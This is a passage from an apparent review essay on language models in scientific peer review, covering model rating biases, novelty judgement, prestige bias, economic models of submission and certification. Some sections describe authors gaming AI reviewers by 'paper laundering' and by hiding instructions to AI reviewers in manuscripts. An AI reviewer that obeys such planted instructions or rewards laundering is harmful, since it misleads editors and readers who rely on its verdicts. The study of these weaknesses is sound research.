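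A defender of the strong claim might answer that merit depends on the community's judgement in the long run. That is more convincing, but it weakens the case against delegating a referee's report to a language model, because the two or three people who read a manuscript before publication contribute very little to that long-run judgement. Many journal referees also never speak to each other. The strong claim therefore gives researchers a good reason to keep debating their priorities and funders a reason to keep panels that meet, but it is a weaker reason for a human to form every verdict.

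### Integrity checks and quality filters

Some developers try to avoid the problem by having models look for observable signs of good research. Hullman, a computer scientist, accepts part of this plan. *Integrity filtering* checks that a paper is what it claims to be. For example, a model can look for plagiarism or invented citations, or run the authors' code to see whether it produces the reported numbers. A paper that fails has a problem, though one that passes may still be worthless. *Epistemic filtering* ranks papers by their scientific value, using signs such as replicability, robustness or an analysis registered in advance. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link detectable signs to research quality and argues that this literature doesn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of filtering.

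Replicability means that repeating a study on new data gives a similar result. Hullman argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to be true. A real effect may often fail to replicate because the experiments are too small to detect it reliably. A false result may replicate every time because each repetition shares the same flaw, such as when the test questions were in a machine learning system's training data. A result can also be true and replicable without being useful to anyone.

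Robustness has similar problems. Researchers can analyse the same data in many reasonable ways, and a "multiverse analysis" runs many of them to see how often the result holds. A result that holds in 90 of 100 analyses is not necessarily 90% likely to be true, because the analyses are not a random sample. Some may answer slightly different questions, and all may rely on the same faulty measurement. Hullman adds that a robustness filter might have discouraged early work on language models, whose gains were uneven across tests. A rule favouring analyses registered in advance would also penalise exploratory research.

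Hullman proposes that developers say how a signal should affect a particular decision. At a minimum, they should state what the signal is, what hidden property it is evidence for, and what the reviewer should do in response. A robustness score, for example, might be the share of analyses in which the result stays significant and in the same direction. It would be evidence of how credible the paper's main claim is, and the reviewer would send papers with low scores to an expert. Developers should also state the assumptions that connect the signal to the property, when those assumptions fail, and how reviewers might misread the score.

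Under a more demanding standard, based on decision theory, developers model how the signal arises and calculate how much it would improve a reviewer's decisions. Hullman used a model fitted to psychology studies to calculate what a reviewer gains from knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated. Both facts helped in judging whether the effect was large relative to the noise, but not whether it ran in the reported direction.

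The tools only raise flags for a human to interpret, but Hullman argues that a busy reviewer is unlikely to work out what a flag means if the tools' developers cannot say. That seems right, though human reviewers who mark a paper down for lacking a replication rarely spell out their assumptions either. Specifying the assumptions would give researchers something definite to disagree about, but it won't settle which research deserves attention, and Hullman doesn't expect it to.

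### What "replicable" can mean

A measure that works well for one purpose can mislead when people use it for another. Lee describes a common way this happens, called "inference by false ascent". People redescribe a measure designed for a specific purpose as measuring something more abstract, and the abstract label then seems to justify uses the measure wasn't designed for. The journal impact factor, for example, began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. It came to stand for "scientific impact", and then people used it to judge individual papers and their authors.

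Lee's main example is a set of machine learning models for predicting whether a study would replicate. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published the models in 2020, having trained them on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated. On further studies the models were right 65% to 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for experts' surveys and prediction markets. But the project that supplied the training data had reported several replication rates, depending on what counted as a successful replication.

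| What counts as a successful replication | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The new study finds a significant effect in the same direction | 36% |
| The team that repeated the study judges that it replicated | 39% |
| The original effect size lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The old and new data together show a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

The developers chose the teams' own judgements because most replication projects had reported them, which meant more data. They then wrote that their model "predicts replicability" and could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that someone judging how much confidence a claim deserves may need the combined evidence instead. A small repeat study can find an effect of the same size as the original but miss statistical significance, and so count as a failure even though it supports the claim.

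In the table, 39% of studies succeed by the teams' judgements and 68% by the combined evidence, so the two definitions disagree about at least 29% of the studies. A model that predicted the teams' judgements perfectly would therefore be right about the combined evidence at most 71% of the time.

Lee proposes a norm, Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientists would scrutinise what an evaluation tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose, rather than how accurate it is in general. They would have to argue about both in public, and the tool's designers would have to respond. Lee acknowledges that this is harder with commercial models, which scientists cannot inspect or alter.

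The norm applies to merit scores. A model whose ratings match past ICLR decisions predicts what ICLR committees accept. Calling that prediction "quality" and using it to choose grant proposals would be a false ascent, however accurate the prediction.

### Ratings that bunch together

Early tests of whether models can predict human judgements of merit were discouraging. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), GPT-4o listed about as many strengths for weak papers (7.28 on average) as for good ones (6.99), while human reviewers found fewer strengths in weaker papers. *Gen-Review* (2025) describes reports on ICLR papers written by models given different instructions. With neutral instructions, only 35 reports rated a paper below the acceptance threshold, and the most common rating was 8 out of 10, a clear acceptance. With instructions to be negative,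 every report recommended rejection.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review papers from three 2025 conferences. They set aside one human rating of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared it with the model's. GPT-4o's ratings almost all fell between 6 and 7, whatever the human rating. Its average rating hardly rose with the human one, so an editor would have learned little even from the order in which it ranked the papers. The narrow range alone would not have made the ratings useless for ranking, since scores of 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 can rank three papers as well as scores of 3, 6 and 9.

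The same model, GPT-4o, behaved very differently as an area chair. Sharma and colleagues gave it the existing reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked for a decision on each. It accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o did. Evidently, GPT-4o could more easily find a judgement of merit in other people's reviews than form one from a paper.

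GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones do better. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three models 300 papers on similar topics submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters, and chosen a third for talks, a greater honour. The table gives the median ratings.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
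|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. As in Baumann and colleagues' comparison, the human ratings had an advantage because they averaged several reports and had influenced the decisions. Even so, the models seem better at rough sorting than at fine ranking, and journals that accept only a small share of sound papers need fine ranking.

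Models have also done poorly at judging ideas that researchers have not yet carried out. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 ratings by experts. The ratings from the best system, which searched the literature before answering, correlated with the experts' at no more than 0.35 on any dimension. Models asked simply to act as judges gave nearly every idea the same mediocre rating.

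Excessive praise may be specific to certain models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that phrases such as "highly recommend" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by humans.

### Recognising what is new

Language models judge novelty poorly on a widely used test, even though they have read far more than any reviewer. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced the test, RINoBench, which pairs research ideas with novelty grades from 1 to 5. The grades come from reviewers of papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. According to *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), models mostly answer 3 or 4 and seldom identify the most or least novel ideas. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives each grade equal weight, while random guessing would score about 20 at most.

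But the test is flawed because models already know many of the ideas. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that current models recognised 72% of the ideas graded 5, compared with 33% of those graded 1. In ordinary answers, they said 58% of the top-graded ideas had already been studied, perhaps because they remembered the papers that introduced them. Zyskind also found that the models' novelty grades separated high-graded from low-graded ideas with an AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5, and that recognition made almost no difference to this figure.

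In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ideas from ICLR 2026 submissions, which appeared after the models were trained, so the models would not remember the papers. They kept only clear cases. Novel ideas came from highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and less novel ideas came from papers at the other extreme. When judging one idea at a time, the models scored between 60.7 and 80.5 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Borderline papers would presumably be harder to judge.

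The models' verdicts were also unstable. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the definition of novelty from the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 60.7 to 71.0, while GPT-5.2's fell from 64.4 to 58.5. An editor who tuned the instructions for one model therefore could not assume that they would suit another. In another test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Having the models search the literature and reason for longer helped little.

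The newest models seem to recognize novelty more often than their ordinary answers indicate. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference on language models and asked six current models whether anyone had studied them. Limited to yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions. Its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. All six models showed this gap, which ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. When an earlier paper did contain the answer and the models had that paper, their answers made this clear at least 88% of the time.

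Much of the problem comes from the models overstating how close the nearest earlier paper is. Of their 43 claims that a cited paper answered, or nearly answered, one of the questions, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. Building the reply from the yes-or-no judgement and the separate checks raised GPT-6-Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. So a reviewer who copies a chatbot's reply to "is this new?" may undervalue an original paper. Reviewers get much better help if they ask for a definite judgement and then check the closest paper. Even then, they know only that the question is open, and many open questions are not worth answering.

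Human reviewers also have trouble with new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau and colleagues had 142 medical researchers score 15 grant proposals without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier literature. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. The low scores for novelty may have been partly justified, since an untried approach is more likely to fail. But they would have worked against a funder that wanted to take risks, and a model trained to reproduce such scores would learn to give novel proposals lower scores too.

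### Famous names and machine-written papers

Human judgements of a paper's merit depend on who wrote it, though they should not. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested this at a computer science conference. Each of about 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for those at top companies. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance, multiplying the odds by 1.58 raises it to about 35%.

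Models show a similar preference. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess ten articles from the journal *PNAS* hundreds of thousands of times between December 2024 and February 2025, changing only the invented author's name and university. The model gave manuscripts slightly lower quality scores when they were labelled as coming from two less prestigious public universities instead of nearby Harvard or Stanford. The scores were 1.0% lower when it acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer, and the share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%.

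Measured the same way as the human result, that change multiplies the prestigious universities' odds of escaping a rejection by about 1.08, so the model's bias looks much smaller than the human one. But a leading journal had already accepted these articles, and they were in little danger of rejection, so a prestigious affiliation could change few verdicts. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline papers, and they had no human reviewers assess the same articles. They also cite an audit of nine models that found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions in machine learning.

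Hiding authors' names from a model is easy, and a model without internet access can't look them up as a human could. But it may still identify them if its training data included earlier versions of the paper or news coverage of it, which is how GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles. Howell and colleagues had to reword titles and abstracts to prevent this. A conference that wants anonymous reviewing by models would have to worry about preprints, just as it does with human reviewers.

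Models may also prefer papers that models wrote. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with machine-written papers on the same topics, using DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer. The machine-written paper won 66% of the pairings and the human one 26%. In 15 of the pairs where the model most strongly favoured the machine-written paper, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. The system that wrote the papers also predicted its results to save time and never ran any experiments, which makes the model's preference more troubling.

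Style explains part of the preference. When Li and colleagues had a model polish the wording of human-written papers without changing their content, the scores rose. DeepSeek-R1 also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers about risks, bias and other critical topics, even after several revisions. Human reviewers at ICLR had given those papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one.

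Evidence from real conferences is less alarming. Sharma and colleagues at first found that, in reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used a model were especially lenient towards papers written with one, by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the difference shrank to 0.10 and could have been due to chance. Reviewers who used models were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers written with a model's help were more often weak. These papers also had human authors, unlike the machine-written ones in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment, so both results may be right. Bias towards machine-written prose probably matters most when nobody has done the research behind a paper.

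### Predicting what will matter later

Most of these tests count a model as right when it agrees with human reviewers, whose judgements may be poor. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) gave several freely downloadable models 142 fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council had assessed in 1994. The best model agreed with the council's experts a little over half as closely as the experts agreed with one another. But Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997 that women in that competition had needed to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores, so a model could have matched the experts more closely by sharing their bias.

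Comparing reviews with what happens to papers after publication partly avoids this problem. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that models' scores correlated with human reviewers' scores at less than 0.16 but tracked some later outcomes better than human reviews did. This is the best evidence here against the claim that models judge merit worse than people, but it is ambiguous, because the models may have favoured clear writing and fashionable topics, which attract citations. Modest advances in busy fields also gather citations sooner than work that changes a field's direction.

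The hardest papers for a reviewer to judge are those that researchers dismiss at first and later admire, and none of these experiments tests models on such papers. Researchers could collect past examples, but a model trained on later literature would already have seen how each paper was eventually received. They could instead record models' judgments of new papers and wait ten or twenty years to check them, but by then nobody would be using those models.

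## How authors adapt to their reviewers, and what a pass is then worth

Most experiments on model reviewers start with a fixed set of papers, but in practice authors decide which papers reviewers see. Authors have some idea of how a journal will judge their work, so they hold papers back, submit them to a less demanding journal or revise them first. Zuckerman and Merton noticed part of this when they credited refereeing with making authors more careful. A new kind of reviewer can therefore change what gets published even if it judges any given paper as well as the old kind.

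### Why authors hold papers back

In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) turn this into a mathematical theory, adapting Adda and Ottaviani's earlier work on grant competitions. In their model, each author has one finished manuscript. Its true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and nobody observes it directly. The author's private estimate of it equals the true quality plus a random error. One elite journal has room for a share *k* of all manuscripts, and a less selective journal publishes everything else. An author who submits to the elite journal loses *c* in trouble and delay, and gains a reward *v* if the paper is accepted. Reviewers give each submission a score equal to the true quality plus an error of their own, and the elite journal accepts papers that score above a bar.

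Two conditions settle who submits and how high the bar is. The first concerns the marginal author, the least confident author for whom submitting is still worthwhile:

*v* × (marginal author's chance of acceptance) = *c*.

The second is that the journal fills its pages, so that the chances of acceptance, added up over everyone who submits, come to *k*.

In one of Bergstrom and Gross's illustrations, the journal has room for 20% of manuscripts, the reward is five times the cost, and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1. Authors then submit if they have at least a 20% chance of acceptance, which works out to 55% of them. The other 45% don't submit, and since their papers are mostly the weaker ones, the journal avoids a good deal of poor work before review begins.

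Now suppose reviewers become less accurate. If the same authors kept submitting, and the journal set its bar so that the marginal author still had a 20% chance of acceptance, every more confident author would have a lower chance than before. The journal would accept too few papers to fill its pages. It therefore has to lower the bar, which raises the marginal author's chance above 20% and makes submitting worthwhile for slightly less confident authors too. The table gives the share of authors who submit at two levels of reviewer error and two levels of cost.

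| Cost of submitting | Reviewer error of 1 | Reviewer error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the reward | 55% | 66% |
| One-tenth of the reward | 74% | 90% |

Authors as a group are worse off when review is noisier. In the top row, their combined costs rise from 55% of their combined rewards when the error is 1 to 66% when it is 2. Reviewers are also worse off, because they have more to read. Readers could be better or worse off.

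When there are several elite journals, authors can send a paper rejected by one to another. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can keep resubmitting them forever. Authors submit only the best 20% of papers, and all of these are eventually accepted. Review then works entirely by deterring authors from submitting weak papers, which are too unlikely to be accepted to be worth sending, and the rejections that good papers collect along the way are "necessary waste". No real journal is like this, but the case shows why tests with planted errors can't measure everything that review contributes. These tests count the flaws that reviewers find in submitted papers, but not the weak papers that authors never sent.

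### Noise and workload

Noise in reviewing and the number of submissions can each increase the other. Editors prefer to invite their most accurate reviewers. When submissions rise, editors have to ask these reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones. Either way, the reports get less accurate, which attracts more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this would continue until every author submitted everything. But the loop magnifies the effect of any outside change, such as a rise in the career rewards for publishing in top journals, and makes a temporary surge last longer.

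The loop has more support in theory than in data. Bergstrom and Gross derive the effect of noise on submissions from their assumptions and do not test it on data. Researchers disagree about whether heavier workloads make review noisier. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, estimate review noise at ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and interpret the results as supporting a link between noise and the number of submissions. *The Review Lottery* found no significant trend in ICLR's review noise over the same years, and the two NeurIPS experiments showed no rise in disagreement either. Conferences recruited many more reviewers as they grew, which may have kept the noise from rising.

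Journals can't compel people to review in the same way. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites eight years of data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that scientists accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. On those figures, scientists accepted at least as many invitations as before, but editors had to ask about twice as many people for each one who accepted, and those who finally agreed may have worked further from the paper's subject.

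### What language models change

Bergstrom and Gross's equations don't include language models, so applying the equations to them requires inference. Language models could affect the burden of submitting, the accuracy of review, and what authors know about their own papers.

The effect of reducing the work of submitting is the easiest to predict. If a model reformats a rejected paper for the next journal and drafts the cover letter, submitting takes less work and many more authors do it, as in the second row of the table. If authors only write more papers, the theory predicts a smaller increase in submissions. Doubling the number of manuscripts, with the same average quality and number of places, would raise submissions in the first example by only about 13%, because the tougher competition would deter authors with weaker papers. This assumes that the number of places stays fixed. But Tang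 and colleagues note that acceptance rates at major venues have stayed fairly stable as submissions grew, so more papers lead to more places and deter few authors.

Achim describes another way that making papers easier to produce could do harm. Weaker researchers used to find it hard to produce an ambitious paper, so editors could judge quality partly by a paper's scope. As papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, and editors have to use more of their reviewers' time to tell them apart. Achim proves that beyond some point the amount of knowledge that review verifies stops growing and may shrink, even if the editor allocates reviewers as well as possible. Reviewers who want their time to benefit science may then offer less of it.

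This result depends on the assumption that editors can't see a manuscript's quality in advance. If they could, making manuscripts easier to produce would not do this damage, so better information at the start would help. Some evidence suggests that editors are losing information instead. Achim cites Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who found that more sophisticated prose went with a higher chance of later publication in manuscripts written without a language model, but a lower chance in those written with one.

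Language models could make reviewers' scores more or less accurate. More accurate scores would reverse the loop. Weak papers would do worse, fewer authors would submit them, and reviewers would have more time for the rest. Comparing reports would miss the part of this benefit that comes from papers never submitted. Careless delegation to models could have the opposite effect. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, points out that reviewers can use models to generate plausible reports without evaluating the paper, and that journals may then seem to gain from having more willing reviewers. An editor with plenty of fluent reports has little reason to suspect that they have become less accurate. Authors might notice before editors do, by seeing which papers are accepted.

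Editors could also have a model judge every submission before deciding which to send to reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples with a single journal, rejecting some papers at this stage makes authors, reviewers and readers better off, and more so when the editor's first impression is more accurate. Journals that share a pool of reviewers reject too few papers this way, because each gets the full benefit of a report but bears only part of the harm from tiring out the reviewer. A cheap and accurate first check might therefore be worth more to science as a whole than to the journal that pays for it.

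Finally, authors can show a draft to a model before they submit. Lu and colleagues observe that no rule restricts this, since authors may share their own manuscripts with anyone. If authors learn something about the true quality of their work from the model's opinion, they submit fewer weak papers. In the first example, halving the error in authors' private estimates of their papers' quality lowers the share who submit from 55% to 48%.

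The result is different if authors can run the same model that the journal uses, because they then learn the journal's verdict rather than the paper's quality. Suppose the test is free and always matches that verdict. Authors will submit only papers that pass, and the journal will accept them all. An author who privately doubts a paper no longer has a reason to hold it back once it has passed, so the journal loses the information it used to get from authors withholding papers they doubted. An author whose draft fails can revise and retest it until it passes.

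### Making submission costly again

Journals could make authors choose which papers to submit. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive about 500 submissions every 60 days and now receives as many in 19, according to Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. The journal has announced a limit on submissions per author. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, explains why this could work. Authors who may submit only a few papers send the ones they rank highest, so a quota uses what they privately know about their papers, much as a high cost does. A fee for each submission also makes authors choose, but some may be unable to afford to submit at all. Under a quota, an author who has an unusually good year can't submit more.

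Bergstrom and Gross are wary of fees, which favour authors at rich institutions, and suggest that journals could pay reviewers instead. Journals could then raise the pay to recruit good reviewers when submissions rise. But people who now review out of duty may decide that the pay isn't worth it.

Tang and colleagues study a lottery in which authors volunteer to have some of their papers rejected at random before review. They show that authors who care enough about the quality of what they read would enter their weaker papers. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly review noise falls as the workload shrinks. Most of their calculations use a value for this that seems far too optimistic, since it implies that removing a tenth of the papers would cut noise by 57%.

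### Writing for the model

Baumann and colleagues tested how easily authors could exploit a model reviewer. They gave a language model the source text of each of the 60 ICLR papers in their sample and an AI-generated review of it. The model rewrote the paper once, without human help, and AI reviewers scored the new version. They tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. Baumann and colleagues call this kind of rewriting "paper laundering".

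The rewriting model ran no new experiments, so the science stayed the same. Most of its changes were stylistic, and cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust" became more common. Some edits added interpretations that the results did not support, which if anything made those papers worse. The papers also became more alike. The average similarity of their abstracts and introductions, measured from embeddings, rose by 6.5%.

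An increase of 0.45 is modest, and a clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score. Only models scored the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether human reviewers would have been less impressed. But each paper was rewritten only once. An author could run twenty rounds of rewriting and testing for five dollars and keep the best version, though nobody knows how much further the scores would rise.

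Human reviewers can also fall for good presentation. Baumann and colleagues answer that a trick that works on one human reviewer may not work on the next, but one rewriting method raised scores more often than it lowered them with all three reviewing models. They add that authors can rewrite a paper this way without breaking any conference's current rules. Some authors have gone further by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid.

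Wilder, in *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, worries less about cheating than about ordinary researchers who learn what a model rates highly and choose their topics and methods accordingly. Suppose a paper has three reviewers, each with a 50% chance of recommending it, and needs two recommendations. Its chance of acceptance is 50%. If a model replaces one reviewer and the author knows that the model will recommend the paper, the chance rises to 75%. If the author knows that it won't, the chance falls to 25%. A model that reviewed every paper would have more influence over what people work on than any single human reviewer, because authors don't know which people will review them but couldn't avoid the model.

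Authors might also let models do more of the writing. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a preference for machine-written papers meant that 78% of them were accepted, compared with 49% of human-written ones.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that conferences should not let a system influence acceptance decisions if authors can easily manipulate it. Hullman replies that no system could fully pass this test, because authors will aim at any criterion that affects their chances. They will also put less effort into whatever the criterion leaves out, such as developing a better theory. She wants reviewers and authors to debate which distortions they can tolerate.

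Hullman is right that every criterion becomes a target, but a target does much less harm when the easiest way to get a better verdict also makes the paper better. If a model finds a false step in a proof, the author's easiest response may well be to repair the proof. But rewording the introduction is easier than running another experiment, so an author might do that instead if the model gives an overall score for quality. Wilder similarly accepts a shared preference for correct proofs but not one among research topics. This is a reason to use models for specific checks of soundness rather than for scoring merit.

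Keeping the reviewing model and its prompt secret might make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them. Lu and colleagues advise journals to keep both under their own control. But Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions, and Wilder wants outsiders to be able to run any system used in review, so that researchers can discover its biases. A journal can't fully satisfy both demands. Secrecy may not give much protection anyway, since the same rewriting method worked on reviewing models from two companies.

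### What the label is worth

Authors put up with review partly because a published paper carries a label showing that it has passed. Economists call this certification. Readers can learn from both the label and its absence. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie (2026) works out what the label is worth when a journal has too few experts to read everything it receives.

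Papers in Fourie's theory are either good or bad, and expert reviewers always judge them correctly but reach only 25% of submissions, chosen at random. The journal can either reject the rest or give them to a fast automatic screen, which passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Approved papers get a label, but readers can't see whether an expert or the screen approved them. The value of the label is the share of good papers among those that have it minus the share among those that don't. Fourie chose the numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from a real journal.

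The table applies the two policies to 800 submissions.

| | 20% good, unread papers rejected | 20% good, unread papers screened | 70% good, unread papers rejected | 70% good, unread papers screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the label | 40 | 226 | 140 | 491 |
| Share of these that are good | 100% | 58% | 100% | 93% |
| Papers without the label | 760 | 574 | 660 | 309 |
| Share of these that are good | 16% | 5% | 64% | 34% |
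| Value of the label | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

When few papers are good, rejecting unread work gives a more valuable label than screening does, because the 96 bad papers that pass the screen make up much of what the journal publishes. The two labels have the same value, about 0.66, when 41% of papers are good, and above that share screening gives the more valuable label.

It seems odd that a label found only on good papers can be worth less than one that sometimes appears on bad ones. The explanation lies in the papers without it. If 70% of submissions are good and the journal rejects whatever its experts can't read, it turns away 420 good papers. A reader who comes across an unlabelled paper should then think it is probably good, so having the label adds little. Screening rescues 315 of those papers, and the ones left without the label are mostly bad. If *g* is the share of good papers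 and *p* is the share that experts reach, the value of the label when the journal rejects unread papers is

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *pg*),

which falls towards zero as *g* approaches 1.

Fourie's value is what the label is worth to the author who holds it, and he says it doesn't measure how much science or society gains. Readers may care about other numbers in the table. A doctor deciding whether to act on a published result mainly wants labelled papers to be good. For the doctor, rejecting unread work is always better, and screening is dangerous when good papers are scarce, because 42% of labelled papers would then be bad. A researcher looking for ideas may care more about missing good papers. With 20% of papers good, rejection leaves 120 of the 160 good papers without the label, while screening leaves 30. The trust version of the erosion argument is about readers in the doctor's position, so a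 screen that made the label more valuable to authors would not answer it.

The doctor's advantage depends on experts never erring. Real reviewers missed most of the major errors planted in medical papers, so labels based on their verdicts contain errors too. A good screen might even detect some kinds of flaw more accurately than a tired expert. When Fourie allows for fallible experts, the more valuable policy can switch twice instead of once as good papers become more common.

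The policy also affects who submits. Suppose 20% of papers in a field are good, and an author thinks their own paper has a 20% chance of being good. The expected gain from submitting, on the same scale as the value of the label, is 0.042 if the journal rejects unread papers and 0.148 if it screens them. If submitting costs 0.1, the author submits only when the journal screens. In his main results, Fourie assumes that submission is free and the set of papers is fixed, but he acknowledges that costly submission can reverse the ranking of the two policies near the point where they are equal. A screen that relieves overworked reviewers could therefore attract more of the weak papers that caused the overload, as in Bergstrom and Gross's loop.

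Readers who see no label on a paper may judge it by where the author works, and how useful that is also depends on what the journal does with unread papers. Suppose that 30% of papers from well-known universities are good and 20% of papers from other places. Among unlabelled papers, the share of good ones then differs between the two groups by 8.5 percentage points if the journal rejects unread work and by 3.4 points if it screens. Rejecting good papers unread therefore gives readers more reason to rely on the author's affiliation, even if the reviewers never knew it. The effect is reversed when both groups produce mostly good work. With shares of 90% and 80%, the difference is 12.1 points under rejection and 19.6 under screening.

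### When authors own the screen

Fourie then lets authors run the journal's screen themselves. An author whose paper would fail can pay to fix what the screen detects. Fourie assumes the fix doesn't change whether the paper is good, so it doesn't help if an expert reads the paper or the journal rejects it unread. It helps only when the paper goes to the screen, which happens 75% of the time.

If showing the label is free and a fix costs *f*, an author whose paper would fail gains from making the fix as long as 75% of the label's value is more than *f*. All such authors therefore make the fix when the label is worth more than *f* / 0.75, and none do when it is worth less. If only some do, the label must be worth exactly *f* / 0.75. Its value then depends on the cost of getting past the screen and no longer on the screen's accuracy in tests. If the fix costs 0.3, for example, the label is worth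 0.4.

If fixing a paper takes little enough effort, every paper that reaches the screen passes. When 20% of papers are good, this lowers the value of the label from 0.52 to 0.25. When 70% are good, it raises the value from 0.59 to 0.76, even though the screen no longer filters anything out. The only papers still without the label are then the 60 bad ones that experts read and rejected, so lacking it is a very bad sign. But the share of labelled papers that are good falls from 93% to 76%, barely above the 70% among all papers. Authors would therefore value the label highly even though readers could learn little from it.

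Experimenters measured model reviewers' detection rates on papers whose authors had not prepared for those systems. The rates in use may be quite different once authors can run the same checks themselves. Fourie reports that in August 2026 the makers of Refine, an AI referee for technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. The economist Luis Garicano predicted that authors would run the tool before submitting, so it would find "nothing new" at the journal.

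Fourie assumes that a fix leaves a paper's quality unchanged. This fits the kind of rewriting that Baumann and colleagues tested, but it is too pessimistic about real mistakes. An author who corrects a wrong statistic that a model flagged has a sounder paper. Readers may learn nothing from the fact that it then passes the journal's check, just as they learn little about an author today from correct spelling, but they still get a paper with fewer mistakes. Automatic checks may therefore do more to make papers sound than to make a pass informative.

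Fourie's results also depend on readers being unable to tell which papers an expert has read. If the journal marked those papers, readers could judge the two groups separately. The doctor could rely on the papers that experts had approved, and the researcher could look through the rest. Authors whose papers had passed only the screen would probably object, and a journal might worry about admitting how many of its papers no expert had read.

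## Trust in reviewers and responsibility for their verdicts

Readers can rarely find out whether an expert read a paper before a journal published it, so they have to trust the journal. According to the trust version of the erosion argument, they have less reason to do so when the verdict came from a model, because no competent person is responsible for it. This could be true even if models made fewer mistakes than people. Whether it is true depends on what readers, authors and editors trust a reviewer to do, and on whether that requires a person or only something that is usually right.

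### Believing what one cannot check

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asked how such beliefs can be rational. Suppose Ann has studied the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and Ben has not. Hardwig argued that Ben has a good reason to believe the claim if he has good reason to think that Ann has done the research needed to support it. This holds even if Ben could never do that research himself, or judge or understand Ann's evidence. If he insisted on checking everything himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. But Ben's reason adds nothing to the evidence about smoking, so a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has that evidence.

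Scientists are often in Ben's position within their own field. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind it was looking for. Hardwig wrote that many authors on such a paper will not know how a given number in it was reached. The authors were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

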